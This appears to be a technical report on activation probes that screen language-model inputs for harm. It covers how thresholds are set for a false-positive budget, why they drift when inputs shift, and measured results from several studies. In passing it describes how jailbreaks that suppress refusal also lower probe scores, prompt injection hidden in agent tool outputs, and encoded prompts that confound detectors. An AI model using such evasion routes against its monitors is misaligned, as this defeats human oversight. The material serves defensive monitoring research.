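# Threshold calibration and false-positive drift of activation probes on shifted inputs

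## What an activation probe decides and how its errors are counted

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores each input using a language model's internal activations. Developers use such probes to screen requests for harm. When a request scores above a fixed threshold, the probe raises an alarm, and the system may block the request or pass it to a reviewer. Most operators set the threshold on a modest collection of benign prompts, which can differ in style, length and subject from what users later send. On those later inputs, the same threshold may flag many more benign requests than its designers planned for. Statisticians have long studied this kind of failure, but most direct measurements on activation probes date from 2026, and many come from preprints by small teams. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already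 runs probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are the activations. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. Each token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect the whole request.

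The most common probe is linear, and Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes a typical recipe. One picks a layer and records its activations for a few hundred prompts with a label of safe or unsafe (450 in his case). Averaging the vectors of the last eight tokens turns each prompt into a single vector. From each coordinate one subtracts its mean over the training prompts and divides by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its raw values are large. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every coordinate, plus one offset. The score of a new prompt is

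*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the standardised activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* the offset. The dot means: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the products. A higher score means that the input is more likely harmful.

The probe's weights define one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score measures how far along that direction an input's activations lie. Only changes along this direction affect the score, whether or not they relate to harm, so a harmless difference in wording or layout can set off an alarm.

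Other designs also produce one score per input but compute it differently. Some probes read a single token. Kramár and colleagues also built probes that use the highest-scoring stretch of a long prompt, because averaging over the whole text dilutes a short harmful passage. All of these probes add little compute, since the monitored model has already computed the activations. Having a second language model of similar size read the same traffic could double the compute.

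### From a score to an alarm

The probe raises an alarm if *s* is greater than the threshold. The default threshold for logistic regression is zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, but an operator can choose another. Some systems have two thresholds. In one design by Kramár and colleagues, the system allows requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a larger model for a decision.

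At any threshold, a probe can err by flagging a benign input or by missing a harmful one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the probe flags. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and one minus the TPR is the share of harmful inputs it misses. The two rates at a given threshold are the probe's operating point.

Each rate depends on both the probe and the inputs in the denominator. Tsatsos ran probes from four base models at the default threshold of zero. They flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, and 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound dangerous. Saying that a probe "has a 2% FPR" is therefore incomplete without naming the benign set.

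The rates also depend on the labels. The alarming but benign prompts in that test came from OR-Bench, a public benchmark whose moderation process had judged them safe, and Tsatsos cautions that his conclusions about them depend on those labels. The unit being counted also affects the rates. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor may have many chances to fire during one AI agent task, so an FPR per dataset row can understate the share of tasks that an alarm interrupts.

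### A running example

Suppose that the scores of benign inputs follow a normal curve, that the scores of harmful inputs follow another of equal spread, and that the two averages lie 2.33 standard deviations apart. Measure every score in standard deviations above the benign average. Each choice of threshold then fixes both rates:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (midway between the averages) | 12% | 88% |
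| 1.28 | 10% | 85% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 75% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 22% |

The row for 1% is easy to check by hand. A normal curve has 1% of its area more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so a threshold there flags 1% of benign inputs. The average harmful score is also 2.33, so the probe misses the half of harmful inputs that score below it.

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from a threshold so high that the probe flags nothing to one so low that it flags everything. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. Gao's formula counts a tie as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means that every harmful input scores above every benign one.

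If harmful and benign scores follow normal curves of equal spread, the AUROC depends only on *d*, the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful score is higher than a randomly drawn benign one. The difference between the two scores is normal, with average *d* and a spread of √2 standard deviations, because their variances add. The difference is therefore above zero with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *z*. For *d* = 2.33, the AUROC is Φ(1.65), or about 0.95.

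In this example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, which most readers would call good, catches half of the harmful inputs at an FPR of 1%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with an FPR too high for any operator to accept. Real scores may not follow normal curves. If a few benign inputs score very high, the threshold for a 1% FPR has to be higher than in the example, which lowers the TPR.

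### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" names two different jobs, and papers on probes use it for both.

To calibrate a probe's threshold, the operator chooses a false-positive budget, which is the share of benign inputs the probe may flag, say 1%. The operator then scores a calibration set of benign inputs and sets the threshold so that 1% of those scores exceed it. This requires no harmful inputs and uses only each score's rank among the benign ones. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse.

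Calibrating a score as a probability means rescaling it so that about 80% of inputs with a value of 0.8 are harmful, for example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the confidences of networks of the time did not match their accuracy. Linear probes have the same defect. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found raw probe scores severely miscalibrated on medical questions, although the probes' AUROC was 6 to 11 points above that of simple measures of the model's own uncertainty. The usual repairs use labelled data to fit an increasing function from raw scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function.

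An increasing function cannot change which of two inputs ranks higher. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no measure of probability calibration because its results depend only on the order of the scores, which any strictly increasing rescaling preserves. Rescaling also did not correct the FPR in *ConformalGuard*, where Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen emails for phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the emails only 11 distinct scores, and a threshold meant for an FPR of 1% gave 4% on the test set. The FPR was still 4% after temperature scaling (which divides the score's log-odds by a constant) or isotonic regression.

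The running example shows why calibrated probabilities do not determine the threshold. At a score of 2.33, the harmful curve is about 15 times as high as the benign one. If half of all inputs are harmful, a perfectly calibrated probability at that score is 94%. If one input in a thousand is harmful, it is about 1.5%. With the threshold at 2.33, the FPR is 1% in both cases, because it is computed only over benign inputs and so does not depend on the prevalence, the share of all inputs that are harmful.

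Probability calibration does not ensure that a threshold keeps its false-positive rate (FPR) on a new dataset. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on one image-safety benchmark and applied them to another. The realised FPR on the second benchmark, averaged across seven models, exceeded 5% with and without probability calibration. Their classifiers were prompted models rather than probes, but thresholds work the same way for both. In this report, "calibration" alone means setting a threshold.

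### The model's own refusals

Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, often in stock phrases, and researchers usually count refusals by searching replies for those phrases. This method misses replies that hedge or decline in other words. Models also refuse some benign requests, an error called over-refusal. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, contains questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" alongside harmful ones that use the same verb.

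A model's refusals therefore have an FPR and a TPR, as any detector does. Because the model gives only one answer to each request, its refusals have a single operating point, whereas a probe has one for every threshold (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*). To compare the two at a matched operating point, the probe's threshold is set so that both have the same FPR on the same benign inputs.

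Developers run a probe alongside refusals in the hope that it will give high scores to some harmful requests that the model answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this can work. It compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered mostly lay closer to refused harmful requests than to benign ones. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The paper uses activations from the earlier position to build a detector, Latent Guard.

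Whether a probe catches harmful requests that the model fails to refuse depends on what its score tracks. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar describe a score as a mixture of a judgment about the request and the model's plan to refuse. If the plan to refuse dominates, a jailbreak that lowers the chance of refusal also lowers the score. Such a probe can still catch more harmful requests than the model refuses, because it also flags those the model came close to refusing, but it cannot catch one that the model is fully willing to answer.

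### How inputs shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to fit or calibrate a probe and the inputs it is later run on, which are then called out-of-distribution. If the operator leaves the threshold unchanged (a frozen threshold), the realised FPR may move away from the budget, which is called false-positive drift. In a threshold failure, harmful inputs still rank above benign ones, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. In a ranking failure, the two groups' scores overlap so much that no threshold separates them well.

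The shifts that researchers have tested for harm probes and their relatives fall roughly into six kinds:

- Curated prompts to real users: Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and then measured on logs of real chatbot traffic.
- Alarming wording: a benign request contains words such as "kill" or "attack".
- Same-topic legitimate requests: in cybersecurity, as Kramár and colleagues note, a defender's question closely resembles an attacker's.
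- Length: probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did not carry over to long ones.
- Language: in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), English-trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model, lost 0.28 of AUROC in languages with little training data when the benign prompts resembled the harmful ones.
- Format: a conversation of several turns replaces a single prompt, or clinical shorthand replaces textbook prose.

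## Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate

Before anyone can measure drift, the operator needs a threshold that meets the budget on inputs like those already collected. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect benign inputs that played no part in training the probe, and remove duplicates.
2. Score them with the finished probe.
3. Sort the scores and take the (1 − budget) quantile as the threshold. With 200 inputs and a budget of 5%, this is the 190th score from the bottom, which leaves ten scores above it.
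4. Flag a new input only if its score is strictly above the threshold.
5. Apply the threshold to a second set of benign inputs and report the share that it flags.

The calibration inputs must be new to the probe because training lowers the scores of the benign prompts it uses. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts, after removing any they had used as benign examples for their main detector. But the calibration prompts still shared a source with the training data for a linear probe, since other Dolly prompts made up 300 of its 800 benign examples. The Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold.

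The word "strictly" matters when scores tie. Suppose 40 of 1,000 benign prompts share the highest score, and the threshold is set at that score. Flagging every prompt at or above the threshold flags 4% of the benign prompts, while flagging only those strictly above it flags none.

### Other ways to choose a threshold

Many probes run at a fixed default instead, such as a probability of 0.5. The FPR and TPR at this default depend on the ratio of harmful to benign prompts in the training data. In the running example, where the averages lie 2.33 standard deviations apart, training on equal numbers of each puts the threshold midway between the averages, and the FPR is 12%. If the training data contain nine benign prompts for every harmful one, an input needs a higher score to reach 0.5, and the threshold rises by log(9)/2.33, or 0.94 standard deviations. The FPR falls to 1.8% and the TPR falls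 from 88% to 59%, although the probe ranks inputs exactly as before.

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, uses a default threshold of zero. At each layer, it takes the cosine similarity between an input's activation and the average activation for refused harmful prompts, then subtracts the similarity to the average for answered harmless prompts. It averages these differences over the layers, so a score above zero means that the input is closer overall to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Zhao and colleagues caution that zero may not be the best threshold because the two clusters overlap, and they leave the search for a better one to future work.

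Mishra and colleagues rebuilt Latent Guard and ran it with a threshold of zero on harmful and harmless requests put in the same jailbreak-style disguises. When trained on 100 refused harmful requests and 100 answered harmless ones, it flagged 45% of the disguised harmless requests (the median over 15 models). A modest change to the training data, adding more harmful requests, raised this to 67% but left the AUROC on their full set of reworded prompts at 0.62. No other threshold would have made the detector work well on these prompts. In every model, the share of harmful requests it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged added up to between 78% and 96%, where random guessing would give 100%.

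An operator can also fix the detection rate, for example by placing the threshold so that 95% of known harmful inputs score above it. The FPR then depends on how well the probe separates harmful and harmless inputs. In the running example it is 25%. For a weaker probe, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart, it is 56%. The 95% detection rate holds only for harmful inputs like those in the sample, and attackers change their methods. Cisco, the network-equipment company, writes in a post on its own detectors that the attacks in a training set are a record of the past rather than a stable sample of future ones.

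| Convention | Threshold in the running example | FPR | TPR | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5, balanced training data | 1.16 | 12% | 88% | both rates |
| Probability 0.5, nine benign prompts per harmful one | 2.11 | 1.8% | 59% | both rates |
| 95% of harmful scores above | 0.69 | 25% | 95% | the FPR |
| 1% of benign scores above | 2.33 | 1% | 50% | the TPR |

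Setting the threshold at a quantile of benign scores works best when false alarms are the main constraint, because benign traffic is plentiful and the operator can measure it directly. However, this method does not measure detection. With a poor probe, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate will produce few false alarms but miss almost everything the probe is meant to detect.

### Why the plain quantile often exceeds its budget

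Minimising one kind of error while holding the other below a chosen limit is called Neyman–Pearson classification. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that the plain quantile does not reliably meet that limit. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, half of them benign on average, with both groups normally distributed. In each data set they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the benign points. Because they knew the true distributions, they could compute each threshold's true FPR, which was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over five subsets, did no better.

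The quantile fails so often because some calibration sets contain, by chance, unusually few high-scoring benign inputs, which makes the threshold too low. With 200 inputs and a 5% budget, the plain quantile has a 58% chance of exceeding the budget, and the excess can be large. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a threshold set on 200 prompts for a 5% FPR could produce an FPR of about 9% on new prompts of the same kind by chance alone, and they treated only rates above that as evidence that the threshold had failed to transfer.

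Tong and colleagues solve this by choosing a higher score from the sorted list, so that the true FPR has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. Suppose the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *n* benign calibration scores, and let *q* be the threshold at which the true FPR equals the budget. The chosen threshold is too low only if it falls below *q*, which happens when fewer than *r* of the *n* scores lie above *q*. The number above *q* follows a binomial distribution, so the operator can compute this probability for every *r* and take the largest *r* that keeps it at or below 5%. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Gao (2026) applies the same rule to activation probes.

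For 200 calibration inputs and a 5% FPR budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, with four calibration scores above it instead of ten. The true FPR of such a threshold averages 5/201, or 2.5%. This safety margin lowers the detection rate. In the running example, a threshold at 2.5% FPR catches 64% of harmful inputs, compared with 75% at 5%. A larger calibration set narrows the gap.

### How many benign inputs a budget requires

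The strictest threshold that this method can take from a calibration set is its highest score. Its true FPR exceeds the budget α only if all *n* calibration scores fall below *q*. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the inputs are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most 0.05 gives

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

For a 5% false-positive budget the result is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 benign inputs. With fewer, even the highest score fails the test, so no threshold chosen from the list has the guarantee. Since log(0.05) is close to −3, dividing 3 by the budget gives a quick estimate of the number of inputs needed.

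| Budget | Benign inputs to certify any finite threshold | Benign inputs to measure the rate within ±50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 160 |
| 5% | 59 | 320 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,000 |

(Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% budget. They appear to have swapped it with the figure for a 5% budget at 90% confidence; the formula gives 29, the number Gao uses.)

The last column gives the number of benign inputs needed to estimate the FPR itself, rather than only to show that it is probably under a limit. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, derives this number from the normal approximation to the binomial. The 95% interval around a measured rate *p* extends about two standard errors either way, or 2√(*p*/*n*) when *p* is small. Setting this margin equal to a chosen fraction *r* of *p* gives *n* ≈ 4/(*r*²*p*),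 which is 16/*p* for a margin of half the rate. With 16,000 benign inputs, a measured rate of 0.1% therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.15%.

Both calculations also apply to the second held-out set. If a probe flags none of 75 benign test inputs, the exact 95% interval for its FPR extends up to 4.8%. A test set this small can reveal an FPR far above 1% but cannot confirm that it is 1% or lower.

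With enough data from one stable source, the quantile works well. Berlin, who works on Cisco's AI security products, tested this on card payments with a fraud detector rather than a probe. Berlin calibrated on 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured the FPR on 139,315 others. Thresholds set for 10%, 1% and 0.1% gave FPRs of 10.05%, 1.02% and 0.1005%. At the 0.01% target, only 13 legitimate transactions scored above the threshold, and the interval for the FPR ran from 0.005% to 0.016%. Retraining changes the scores, so Berlin refits the mapping from scores to FPRs for every detector release and gives users a rescaled score on which 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% FPR.

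*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for setting a threshold with fewer benign inputs than the minimum. It assumes that the measurements of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and computes the threshold from estimated averages and spreads, with no minimum sample size. The paper uses a lung-cancer data set in which the class to protect has only 31 patients, about half of the 59 that a 5% limit requires. For a probe, the method relies on a fitted curve in the far tail, where there are no data to check it, and a few benign prompts with very high scores would make the threshold unreliable.

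### What the guarantee assumes

The 95% confidence depends on the calibration inputs being independent draws from the same benign distribution the probe will be used on. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use related rank arguments, starts from a similar assumption, though some variants relax it. If the new traffic differs from the calibration set, the binomial calculation gives no guarantee about the realised FPR, however many inputs were used.

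Calibration examples can easily fail to be independent without anyone noticing. Fifty-nine rewrites of one prompt, or 59 steps of one conversation, carry far less information than 59 unrelated prompts. The guarantee also applies to the average over all benign inputs, so a threshold can keep the overall false-positive rate within 5% and still flag a much larger share of requests from one group of users. It also holds only for one threshold set once, so an operator who tries several probes on the same calibration data and keeps the most favourable result has to correct for the number of attempts.

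### Counting alarms per task

Operators usually care about the false-alarm rate per task, which can be far higher than the rate per check. If each check has a 5% FPR and the checks are independent, the chance of no alarm in ten checks is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so 40.1% of benign tasks trigger at least one alarm. With 20 checks, 64.2% do.

Checks within one task are rarely independent, as they share a user, a subject and most of their text. Gao gives the limits for any kind of dependence. The rate per task is lowest, equal to the rate per check, if the same tasks trigger every alarm. It is highest, at *n* times the rate per check (capped at 100%), if no two alarms fall on the same task. For ten checks at 5%, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. More rows do not narrow this range, because a per-row rate does not measure how often alarms fall on the same task.

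The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks, the unit that a false alarm disrupts. For each benign task, the operator records the highest score over all its checks, then applies the quantile rule to those maxima. This accounts for any dependence between checks within a task. The calibration data is now counted in tasks, so a 5% false-positive rate per task needs 59 independent benign tasks, and a thousand steps from 20 tasks are too few.

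### Gao's four settings

Gao's study is the most direct test so far of whether a good activation probe gives a usable alarm under these rules. It is the work of a single author at Alibaba Cloud, and its four settings are case studies, not a sample from which to estimate how often probes fail. None of the four probes detects harmful requests as such, but the route from score to alarm is the same:

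- Models Under Pressure: the probe judges whether an input describes a high-stakes situation. The unit is one input.
- LASR: before the model writes anything, the probe predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, will refuse. The unit is one request.
- AgentDojo: an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool that an agent uses, and the probe predicts whether the agent (Qwen2.5-7B) will carry them out. The unit is one test case, which the agent attempts ten times.
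- ST-WebAgentBench: the probe reads a browser agent's activations before each action in a customer-management program and predicts task failure. The unit is one task template.

In each setting Gao fixed thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, using only the maxima of benign units, and then applied them to test data. The results for the probe alone were:

| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: realised FPR, TPR | 10% budget: realised FPR, TPR |
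|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had asked for a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets. No probe reached it, and neither did a joint monitor that combined the probe with predictions from the visible text. The joint monitor had AUROCs of 0.957 on Models Under Pressure and 0.935 on LASR, but its TPRs at the 5% budget were 64.2% and 71.9%. Adding activations to the text-based monitor raised the TPR at that budget by 26 points on Models Under Pressure and 11 points on LASR.

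Part of the shortfall occurs because the threshold is conservative. With 69 benign units, only the highest score can be certified as a threshold for a 5% budget. Its expected FPR is 1.4%, and the probe realised 1.0%. This explains less of the shortfall on LASR, which had over five times as many units. When Gao replaced the certified thresholds with plain quantiles, the probe's TPR rose to 81.3% at the 10% budget, with a realised FPR of 11.4%, but only to 74.8% at the 5% budget. The rest of the gap at 5% comes from overlap between the two groups of scores, which more calibration data would not remove. The LASR test set also shares 207 of its 969 requests with the training data. On the other 762, the probe's AUROC was 0.942 and its TPR was 70.7% at the 5% budget and 76.6% at the 10% budget, so the shared requests do not account for the main result.

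Training for a high AUROC can be the wrong goal when a monitor must operate at a low FPR. In an exploratory run on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81.1% at the 10% budget, up from 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at 5% did much worse than the original (57.4% against 71.9%), so the run illustrates that the two measures can move in opposite directions but does not establish a training method.

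In AgentDojo, false-positive rates exceeded the 10% budget. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign maxima, which gave an expected FPR of about 5%, but the probe flagged 14 of the 75 benign test units (18.7%) and the joint monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more alarms would have a probability of 0.17% if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The monitor that read only the visible text also flagged 15 of 75, which suggests that the test cases differed from the calibration cases in some way that had little to do with activations.

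The AgentDojo unit complicates that reading because a case counts as benign through its safe attempts and as harmful through its unsafe ones. As a result, 31 cases counted on both sides, and the rates are not quite an ordinary FPR and TPR. The excess also depended on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recomputed the results with one, three or five attempts and recalibrated each time, the joint monitor's realised rate was between 10.6% and 11.8%. The test held 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the support insufficient.

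In the same setting, a second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But it detected none of the 38 harmful cases at an allowed false-positive rate of 5%, and only four at 10%. With the 5% limit, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall, but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack.

In ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration data contained only 23 independent benign templates, and a 10% false-positive budget needs 29. Gao's rule therefore set the threshold to infinity for both budgets, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than an FPR of zero, because a probe that cannot fire has not met a budget in any useful sense. The test set held 2,237 scored steps but only 28 benign templates.

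## Why a threshold stops holding when the inputs change

When benign inputs no longer resemble the calibration set, their activations change, but the probe's weights and threshold stay the same. The score formula shows how this affects the false-positive rate.

### From activations to scores

If the average standardised activation of benign inputs changes by Δ, their average score *s* = *w* · *x* + *b* changes by *w* · Δ, so only the part of Δ along *w* matters. The spread of the scores also depends only on how much the activations vary along *w*, so a more varied group of users can widen the spread without changing the average.

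Tiny changes in thousands of coordinates can add up to a much larger change in a probe's score. Suppose a probe has 4,096 weights of equal size, the coordinates vary independently, and each one moves by 0.01 standard deviations in the direction that raises the score. The average score then rises by 4,096 × 0.01/√4,096, or 0.64 standard deviations, and a 1% FPR becomes 4.6%. Real activations are correlated, so the actual increase would differ. Detecting a change of 0.01 in a single coordinate would take about 40,000 inputs.

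Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the size and direction of such a change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, and compared its activations on the same benign prompts before and after. Twenty-five training steps on a safety dataset moved the benign average by 51 standard deviations, measured as the length of the shift vector across 4,096 coordinates. The shift was almost at right angles to the probe's weights, with a cosine of 0.041, but it still moved the average 2.1 units along them (0.041 × 51). The share of harmful prompts caught at the old threshold rose by 27 percentage points. Averaged over layers, the FPR was off its 1% target by a factor of about ten. The same number of steps on ordinary instructions moved the average by 29 standard deviations with a cosine of −0.001, and the FPR was off by a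 factor of about 1.6. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Why a small move matters in the tail

In the running example, the threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% FPR, but another 2.4% of benign inputs score within half a standard deviation below it. If all benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, those inputs cross the threshold and the FPR becomes 3.4%. If they rise by a full standard deviation, it becomes 9.2%.

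The stricter the budget, the larger the multiple:

| Budget | Threshold | FPR if benign scores rise by 0.5 | FPR if they rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 13% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 1.8% |

If benign scores rise by one standard deviation, a 10% false-positive rate grows about fourfold and a 0.1% rate about eighteenfold. The 10% threshold still produces many more extra false alarms, so which threshold is more fragile depends on whether the operator counts added alarms or compares the new rate with the old one. These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed. If benign scores have a heavier tail, the same shift usually multiplies the rate by less.

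A wider spread also raises the FPR. If the benign average stays the same and the spread grows by half, the threshold is only 2.33/1.5 = 1.55 new standard deviations above the average, and the FPR becomes 6.0%. Shire and Kim tested whether the average and spread are enough to account for real changes in the FPR. They shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new average and spread, then counted how many crossed the old threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 test cases, compared with 46 when they only shifted the scores. This calculation does not forecast the change, because it takes the average and spread from the same prompts whose FPR it explains.

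### Threshold failure and ranking failure

Harmful inputs usually move as well. If the harmful scores also rise by 1, the TPR goes from 50% to 84% while the AUROC stays at 0.95, because the AUROC compares scores with each other and never with the threshold. Other combinations look alike from some angles and differ sharply from others:

| Change in the scores | FPR | TPR | AUROC | TPR after resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR |
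|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 0.95 | 50% |
| Benign and harmful both rise by 1 | 9.2% | 84% | 0.95 | 50% |
| Benign and harmful both fall by 1 | 0.04% | 16% | 0.95 | 50% |
| Only benign scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 50% | 0.83 | 16% |
| Benign spread grows by half | 6.0% | 50% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 1% | 16% | 0.83 | 16% |

When benign and harmful scores shift together, only the threshold is wrong, and a new one restores the original operating point. When the two groups move closer or overlap more, the probe ranks inputs less accurately. A new threshold can still bring the FPR back to 1%, but the probe then detects fewer harmful inputs. An operator who looks only at benign inputs sees the same 9.2% FPR whether or not the harmful scores also rose, and so cannot tell how much detection a new threshold would lose.

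(For the wider spread, the square root of the summed variances replaces the √2 in the AUROC formula. In *When Less is More* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, the formula differed from the measured AUROC by less than 0.004 on average.)

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrates the difference between translation and attenuation on constructed data, where the true change is known. Quantisation motivated the experiment, because storing a model's weights at lower precision can add constant offsets to its activations. Varshney generated 1,200 points with 64 coordinates each and fitted a classifier. He then changed the data along the classifier's direction, either by translation, which adds a constant to every score, or by attenuation, which shrinks the useful signal but leaves the other variation the same size.

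| Change | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy after refitting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Small translation | 0.804 | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Large translation | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% |
| Signal shrunk to 0.6 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Signal shrunk to 0.3 | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% |

After the large translation, accuracy was close to chance, but the AUROC had not changed. Varshney compared the refitted threshold with a classifier retrained from scratch on the changed data. Refitting recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large translation, but only 17% and 37% of the accuracy lost to the two attenuations. In the first row, where there was nothing to repair, the refitted threshold was slightly worse than the old one. Because the data were constructed, the experiment shows what each statistic can detect, but not how often either change happens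 in practice.

### Telling the two apart

Telling whether the threshold or the probe's ranking has failed requires labelled positive and negative inputs from the new distribution. One compares the AUROC on these inputs with the AUROC on the original data, then refits the threshold on part of the new data and measures the error on the rest. If the AUROC and the error both match their original values, only the threshold has failed. If the AUROC is lower and the error stays high, the ranking has failed, and fixing it requires changing the probe's weights or features.

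Balanced error is the average of the FPR and the share of harmful inputs missed, and guessing gives 50%. If the scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow normal curves of equal spread, the lowest balanced error that refitting the threshold can achieve is 12% at an AUROC of 0.95, 22% at 0.86 and 36% at 0.70.

Real probes can end up at the bad end of that range. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained a linear probe for each of five open models on 100 blunt harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test. They fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. After he refitted the threshold on other pairs, the balanced error was still 23% to 33%. This is about what the normal curves predict for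 those AUROCs, so moving the threshold could not have helped much more.

The harmful request still outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. The gap likely arises because the topic also affects the score. A legitimate question about malware can score above a harmful question on a milder topic, so a single threshold for all topics can misclassify requests even when the scores rank them correctly within each topic.

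New weights did help. For three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs, and they had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 and balanced errors of 4% to 11% on held-out pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original weights did not capture it. Some of the distinction may be a matter of wording, however, since classifiers that used only the text reached AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.955 after the same kind of training. The pairs also came from language models, and Schwarz reviewed the labels himself.

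When the same prompts exist in an old and a new form, such as before and after a format change, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones, which requires no labels. A translation, which moves every score by the same amount, gave a slope of 1 and a perfect fit. The two attenuations gave slopes of 0.69 and 0.45, and the fit became looser. The check does not apply to new traffic from different users, because those prompts have no old versions to compare with.

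Testing a probe on shifted inputs can mislead if only the harmful inputs are shifted. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method related to activation probes, in which a tree-based classifier computes a harmfulness score from the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When only the harmful prompts were encoded, in schemes such as base64, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, which looks like a moderate loss. When the benign prompts were encoded too, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, and the score no longer ranked harmful prompts above benign ones. In the first test, the score could separate the two groups by distinguishing encoded text from plain text, which a simple count of character variety did almost perfectly.

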